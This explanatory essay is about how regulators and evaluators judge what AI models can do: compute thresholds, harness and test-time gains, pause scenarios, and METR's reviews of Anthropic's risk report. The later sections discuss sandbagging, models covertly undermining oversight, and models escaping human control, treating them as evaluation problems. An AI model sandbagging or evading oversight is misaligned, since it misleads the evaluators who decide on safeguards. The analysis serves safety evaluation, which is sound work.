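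The difference between them also doesn't prove that open models are especially weak in cybersecurity. A fairer test would have one evaluator measure both abilities in the same model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. It found that the model roughly matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capabilities and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cybersecurity. On CAISI's tests, the model was therefore about two months closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall.

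Other cyber tests give different results. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. Post-training alone can change a model's position. Z.ai, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), says GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training".

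Benchmark results also depend on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of about four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this and warns that its general index may understate the gap.

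## Using a score or a compute threshold to judge what a model could do later

Epoch AI's index reflects how models performed when evaluators tested them. Regulators and safety teams also have to judge what a model could do months later, after users have improved the harness, spent more on each task or trained the weights further. They rely mostly on the amount of compute used in training and the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

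### The European Union's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose "systemic" risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a computer's basic calculations). The developer must then assess and reduce those risks. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risks.

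In a 2025 article written with staff from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI explains why compute thresholds were reasonable when legislators drafted them. Pretraining then took up 90% to 99% of training compute, and more of it fairly reliably produced a better model. RL has since weakened that connection. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, and o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it, scored 77%. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, so it would hardly have changed the total a regulator counts. Part of the gain came from a larger test-time budget, since o1-high reasons for much longer before it answers.

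Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. A regulator who counts only the small model's training compute misses the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. The AI Act does count compute used to generate synthetic training data, but the usual totals leave out the separate reward models that grade answers during RL.

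Kimi K2.5, which Cursor retrained to make Composer 2, may have started below the EU's threshold. Its pretraining took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate from active parameters and training tokens. That is a little over half the threshold, though Moonshot's post-training would add to it. Cursor's retraining then raised the model's scores considerably in Cursor's harness. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Training that uses much less compute than that can still improve a model a great deal.

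Epoch AI still sees a use for compute thresholds. Developers know roughly how much compute a model will take before they train it, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and it means the same thing at every company. These properties make compute good enough for choosing which models to examine, but it is a poor basis for deciding how dangerous they are.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide from July 2025 that helps developers meet their duties under the AI Act, covers how to examine a model. Developers who sign it agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include adjusting the test-time budget, harness, tools and prompts, or fine-tuning the model. Their tests should match both what a malicious user could realistically achieve and the conditions in which they expect people to use the model.

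### Measuring later gains in units of training compute

To judge how far a model might outgrow its training compute, a regulator would need to compare a better harness with a larger training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for this, the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

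C is the compute used to train the original model. C′ is the compute a developer would need to train a model that performs as well without the new technique as the original does with it. A gain of 5 means the technique improved performance on that test as much as using five times the training compute would have. The definition assumes both models use their training compute as efficiently as possible.

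Toolformer is a 2023 model with about 6 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although the original model was trained with 1.5 × 10²² operations, about a twentieth of GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³. Davidson and colleagues report the gain as equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute, because Toolformer did better than GPT-3 rather than just matching it. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the original training compute.

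Toolformer also had a translation tool, but it did not significantly improve translation. The gain from one technique on one model therefore ranged from a factor of 1 (no gain) to more than 20, depending on the task.

Davidson and colleagues worked out such figures from other researchers' published results. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some above 20.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per use, as a multiple of the original |
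|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Reasoning step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| An agent that searches among possible actions (LATS) | More than 10 on programming | None | 80 |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, more than 67 on mathematics | 10% | 1 |
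| Training on human preferences (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | 1 |

If a technique raises a test score as much as five times the training compute would, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations and using the technique will perform on that test like an unimproved model at the EU threshold of 10²⁵. This equivalence doesn't extend to the model's other abilities. InstructGPT's preference training improved instruction following as much as 3,900 times the pretraining compute would have, but it didn't improve the model's overall ability to the same extent.

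The individual figures are rough, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. They ran no experiments of their own, and some comparisons involve models from different developers. GPT-3 was also trained inefficiently by later standards, with 175 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens. A better-trained model could probably have matched Toolformer with less compute, which would make the gain smaller than 20.

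The estimates are also three years old, and the gains could now be smaller or larger. Current models already come with preference training, step-by-step reasoning and practice with tools, so a user can't get those gains again. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning in the newer models available in 2023. On the other hand, several techniques worked only once models were large enough, and today's models can use harnesses that would have been useless to GPT-3. Epoch AI also reported in 2025 that the compute spent on reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, so the old finding that later training costs less than 1% of pretraining no longer describes what the leading developers do.

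### Spending more on each task

Test-time budget is the easiest layer for an outsider to change, since it takes only money. In an early case from the table above, GPT-3.5 in the LATS harness used about 80 times the usual computation per problem and beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a programming test, although GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe more recent examples in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model matched larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, when a new method let it use far more compute at test time. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. This matters for safety policy because a developer can put filters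 around a closed model but has little control over published weights. If extra test-time compute closes part of the gap between open and closed models, a malicious user may not need the closed one.

The size of the effect varies widely between models. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 scored much higher with a higher step limit, while GPT-5.5 gained little. METR found almost no benefit from a larger token budget for Claude Opus 4.5. Goemans and colleagues say that larger budgets did little for models before 2024, and that RL made later models much better at using them. A budget that was large enough for one generation of models may therefore be too small for the next.

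An evaluator can deal with this by testing at several budgets and plotting the results. Over a limited range, the scores may follow a line such as

score = a + b × log₁₀(budget).

Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks with 2 million tokens per task and 40% with 20 million. If each tenfold increase in tokens keeps adding 10 percentage points, it will solve 50% with 200 million. The gains must shrink eventually, because no score can exceed 100%, and they may shrink much earlier. But a score that is still rising at the largest budget tested is not the model's limit, and a reader who sees only the 40% can't tell that it was still rising.

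Evaluators also have less to spend on each task than a determined user might. A benchmark with 500 tasks and five attempts at each needs 2,500 runs. Someone who wants to break into one computer system can spend the same money on that system alone.

Goemans and colleagues consider test-time computation easier to forecast than harnesses, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between it and performance. Nobody has a comparable rule for predicting when someone will think of a better harness.

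### What a pause on training would leave free

In September 2026, after a series of incidents with misaligned models, Cotra (2026) reported in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed their RL training to improve safety. Several researchers and company leaders wanted the whole industry to slow down soon. Others have proposed stopping the construction of new data centres, which has the practical advantage that inspectors can see a data centre and measure its electricity use.

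These measures affect different layers. A ban on large pretraining runs would stop new base models, but developers could still retrain existing ones, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. A slowdown in RL would not restrict pretraining. A limit on data centres would restrict all large-scale training and, to some extent, how much computation users can buy for each task. None of these measures would do much to restrict harnesses, prompts or written instructions for particular jobs, which are short programs and text files that anybody can copy. People who hold this view conclude that a pause would slow AI progress but would not stop improvements in what existing models can do.

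A reliable checker could raise a model's success rate well above its benchmark score without further training. If a model solves a task on half of its attempts and a program can recognise a correct solution, a second attempt raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%, and a third to 87.5%. This applies to finding software flaws, for example, because a program can test whether an attack succeeds. According to Goemans and colleagues, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown flaw in real software.

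The best reply is that all of this depends on the weights. Suppose the same model has a 50% chance on 40% of a set of tasks and no realistic chance on the rest. One attempt gives a score of 20%, two give 30% and three give 35%, but no number of attempts gives more than 40%. A new tool or better instructions might let the model do some of the other tasks, but for many of them it may lack the knowledge or judgement. In that case, each further technique adds less than the one before. Goemans and colleagues take this objection seriously and note that most of the impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier.

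They answer that even if the best models set the upper limit, cheap improvements let more people reach a given level below it. A group that could never train a model can still build a harness. In autumn 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex one around Claude Code for a spying campaign. The answer is fair, but it concerns who can do harm more than how capable AI can become. On the second question, the view that the best models set the limit looks stronger, because the jump from GPT-4o to o1-high needed new training as well as a bigger budget, and the gains from larger budgets alone have ranged from large to almost none. A strict pause would probably remove the largest source of new abilities but still allow real gains in fields where software can check the answers. How large those gains would be after several years is unknown, since no capable model has gone that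 long without a successor.

### Reading a low score

A policy that depends on what a model cannot do needs evidence of inability, which is harder to get than evidence of ability. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, unless the grader was faulty or the answer had leaked. But a model could fail even if it is capable, because of a poor prompt, a missing tool, a small compute budget or a refusal. It could also be sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose.

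Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. An evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a certain task. If it can, the test setup will bring the ability out 70% of the time. If it can't, a lenient grader will pass it by mistake 5% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model has the ability is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 93%.

After a failure it is

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 24%.

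A pass makes it nearly certain that the model has the ability, but after a failure there is still about a one in four chance that it does. Better elicitation lowers that chance. If the setup would bring out the ability 95% of the time, the chance after a failure is 5%.

Repeating the test reduces only the effect of chance on the score. If the harness lacks a necessary tool, the model will fail every time, including when a second evaluator runs it in the same harness.

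Some users also have resources that no evaluator can test with. Goemans and colleagues call the resulting improvement "asset gain", and give the example of a government that combines a model with classified data or weapons expertise. They cite Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute. That is a generous reading, because fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute more than 67-fold on mathematics. The figure passed 2,000 only when the model also generated many answers and submitted the most common one.

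An evaluator can't establish the most a model could ever do, so Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what a particular kind of attacker, with given resources, could get out of the model within a given time. This narrower question can be answered, and it is close to the Code of Practice's requirement to match realistic malicious users. Goemans and colleagues also want developers to retest released models when new techniques appear, and to watch public leaderboards for harnesses that outperform their own. Most of these researchers work for Google DeepMind, which would benefit if some of the responsibility moved to the companies that build products on its models. But they still expect developers to assess the risks of their models with standard harnesses and larger budgets.

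A safety margin is needed because some uncertainty remains. Davidson and colleagues proposed that protective measures should begin at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. The Code of Practice also calls for a margin, which should allow for improvements made after the assessment and for capabilities that elicitation missed.

Suppose specialists decide that a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 60% of a set of tasks, and they expect better harnesses and larger budgets to add up to 1 unit of log-odds before the next assessment. A score of 60% has log-odds of about 0.41, so the developer should act when the model reaches −0.59, a score of about 36%. The 1 unit is a guess. The model may become dangerous between assessments if the guess is too small, and the developer will restrict harmless models if it is too large.

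### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's second report on catastrophic risk, published in August 2026, relies heavily on this kind of evidence. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

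The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) starts with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine its oversight. Lacking this ability would limit the harm a misaligned model could do. It would also make the rest of the evidence more believable, because finding little misbehaviour is a much better sign if models can't hide it. Underestimating this one ability would therefore weaken several parts of the argument.

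In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

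The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Even so, the conclusion is worrying for a safety policy, because limited capability is the one protection that developers are working to remove. That protection could disappear with the next model, or weaken when the same weights run in a better harness. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own argument, that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale."

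Something similar may already have happened with the automation of AI research, which the report treats separately. Anthropic kept its rating at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. A test that models nearly always pass is no longer evidence that they lack an ability. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had access to extensive non-public data for this review.

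Harder tests would help, but they are difficult to build quickly enough. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's own tests of public models that abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Methods for measuring intentions are even less developed. Cotra writes that no settled method exists for finding out whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months.
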